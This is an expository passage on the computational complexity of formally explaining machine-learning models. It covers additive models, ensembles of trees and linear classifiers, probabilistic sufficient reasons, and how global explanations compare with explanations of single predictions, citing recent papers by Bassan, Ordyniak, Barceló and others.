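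The global question also becomes easy if the features can take any value in a range and the curves are smooth. Consider the classifier 3·x₁ + 3·x₂ + x₃ again, in which x₃ never mattered. If x₁ can be 0.9 and x₂ is 0, the total is 2.7 when x₃ is 0 and 3.7 when x₃ is 1. Those totals fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so x₃ now matters. When the other features can bring the total as close to the threshold as one likes, any feature whose curve isn't flat will change some prediction, so a computer only has to check whether the curve is flat.

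The local task becomes hard if a neural network computes each curve, because finding the highest and lowest points of such a curve is hard. Bassan and colleagues report the same difficulty for explainable boosting machines with unrestricted numerical features. This seems inconsistent with the usual way of building them, which gives each curve at most one more step than there are splits, so a program can find the curve's highest and lowest points by listing the steps. In any case, these models usually sort numerical values into bins before training, which Bassan and colleagues recommend because it makes explanations easier to compute.

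### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, for example by majority vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied only explanations of single predictions and found that combining even very simple models, such as two linear classifiers, can make these explanations hard to compute. Suppose one classifier outputs yes when a total is at least 1,000 and the other when it is at most 1,000. Both output yes only when the total is exactly 1,000, and determining whether any inputs give that total is again the subset-sum problem.

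Ensembles of trees are hard to explain when there are many trees, even if each tree is small. With a small fixed number of trees, several questions take polynomial time, including whether a given set of features is sufficient for a prediction, because a computer can check every combination of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while a hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The paper therefore recommends using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is hard even for a single tree.

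This advice is useful when a program has to produce explanations. But a person might well prefer two short linear formulas to three trees with 100 leaves each, even though the formulas are in the harder class.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

A global sufficient reason has to cover every possible input, so it must include even a feature that changes only one prediction in a billion. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) acknowledge that such a reason often includes nearly all the features, which makes it uninformative. They study a looser version, in which fixing a set of features S only has to preserve the prediction with a probability of at least δ. The global version averages this probability over all inputs.

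In the first classifier, if all eight inputs are equally likely, the averages are as follows.

| Features fixed | Average chance that the prediction stays the same |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| x₂ and x₃ | 62.5% |
| x₁ | 81% |
| x₁ and x₂, or x₁ and x₃ | 87.5% |
| All three | 100% |

With δ = 0.8, x₁ alone is a global reason. Knowing this is more useful than knowing that all three features matter. With δ = 0.85, there are two smallest global reasons rather than one. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that there can be exponentially many such reasons.

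The global task is still easier in important cases, because fixing an extra feature never lowers the global average, though it can lower the local probability. For example, suppose the answer is yes for the input (0, 1, 1) and for 62.5% of random inputs. Fixing x₁ at 0 lowers that share to 25%. A program that explains a single prediction by removing features one at a time may therefore stop too early, when it could have removed two features together. For the global task, the same program always ends with a set from which no feature or group of features can be removed. It takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, while the local task is NP-hard.

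The result extends to any model that makes its predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks, if one calculates the probabilities from a fixed dataset. But this changes the question. If no two flats in the records have the same size, fixing a flat's size leaves only that flat to compare with, so the prediction stays the same. Size would then count as a perfect global reason even for a model that ignores size. Sorting the flats into size bands would reduce the problem, but the answer would depend on how the bands were chosen.

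### How much a global reason reveals

An explanation of one prediction can reveal far more about the whole model than a global explanation does. For example, a classifier with three yes-or-no features has eight possible inputs, and there are 256 ways to assign yes or no to them. Of these, 218 depend on all three features, so learning that the smallest global reason is "x₁, x₂ and x₃" rules out only 38 possibilities. The local reason for (1, 0, 0) is that the answer is yes whenever x₁ is 1. Learning this fixes four of the eight answers and leaves only 16 possibilities.

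The global task is easier for trees partly because a global sufficient reason contains so little information. It identifies the features that the function ever depends on, but not in which direction they change the answer or how they combine. Someone needs to know both to anticipate the model's predictions, as the whole-model standard requires.

In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) use "global explanation" for something more informative, a set of feature values that guarantees a particular answer for every case that has them. In the example, "x₁ is 1" guarantees a yes, and so does "x₂ and x₃ are both 1". If x₁ is 0 and at least one of the other features is also 0, a no is guaranteed. Together, these rules describe the whole classifier.

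With this definition, explaining the whole model is no longer easier than explaining one prediction. For a single decision tree, it is easy to find a rule from which no condition can be dropped, but there is probably no polynomial-time method for finding the shortest rule. The same is true of finding the shortest explanation of one prediction. For lists and sets of if-then rules, even finding a rule without superfluous conditions is hard. Trees are therefore easier to explain globally when the explanation is a list of relevant features, but not for every kind of global explanation.

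### Worst cases and human effort

Barceló and colleagues present their results as a comparison between a formal measure of interpretability and common opinion. They don't claim to have found the right definition, and they concede that the ranking of models depends on which questions one picks. The measure also doesn't follow human understanding closely. Linear classifiers and neural networks are in the same class on the global task, although a person who knows the weights can say which way each feature pushes the answer in a linear classifier, but usually not in a neural network.

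Complexity classes also describe how the work grows in the worst case, which may never occur in practice. Rule lists are among the harder models in Ordyniak and colleagues' analysis, but the stroke list from Letham and colleagues uses only five conditions and three age bands. These distinguish 96 kinds of patient, which a computer can check instantly.

Polynomial or otherwise improved growth doesn't guarantee that a method is useful. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis begins to do better than trying every combination at about 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

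A fast method for finding the smallest reason shortens the search for an explanation but doesn't make the explanation easier to understand. A list of 400 relevant features would be just as hard for a person to take in even if a computer had found it in polynomial time.
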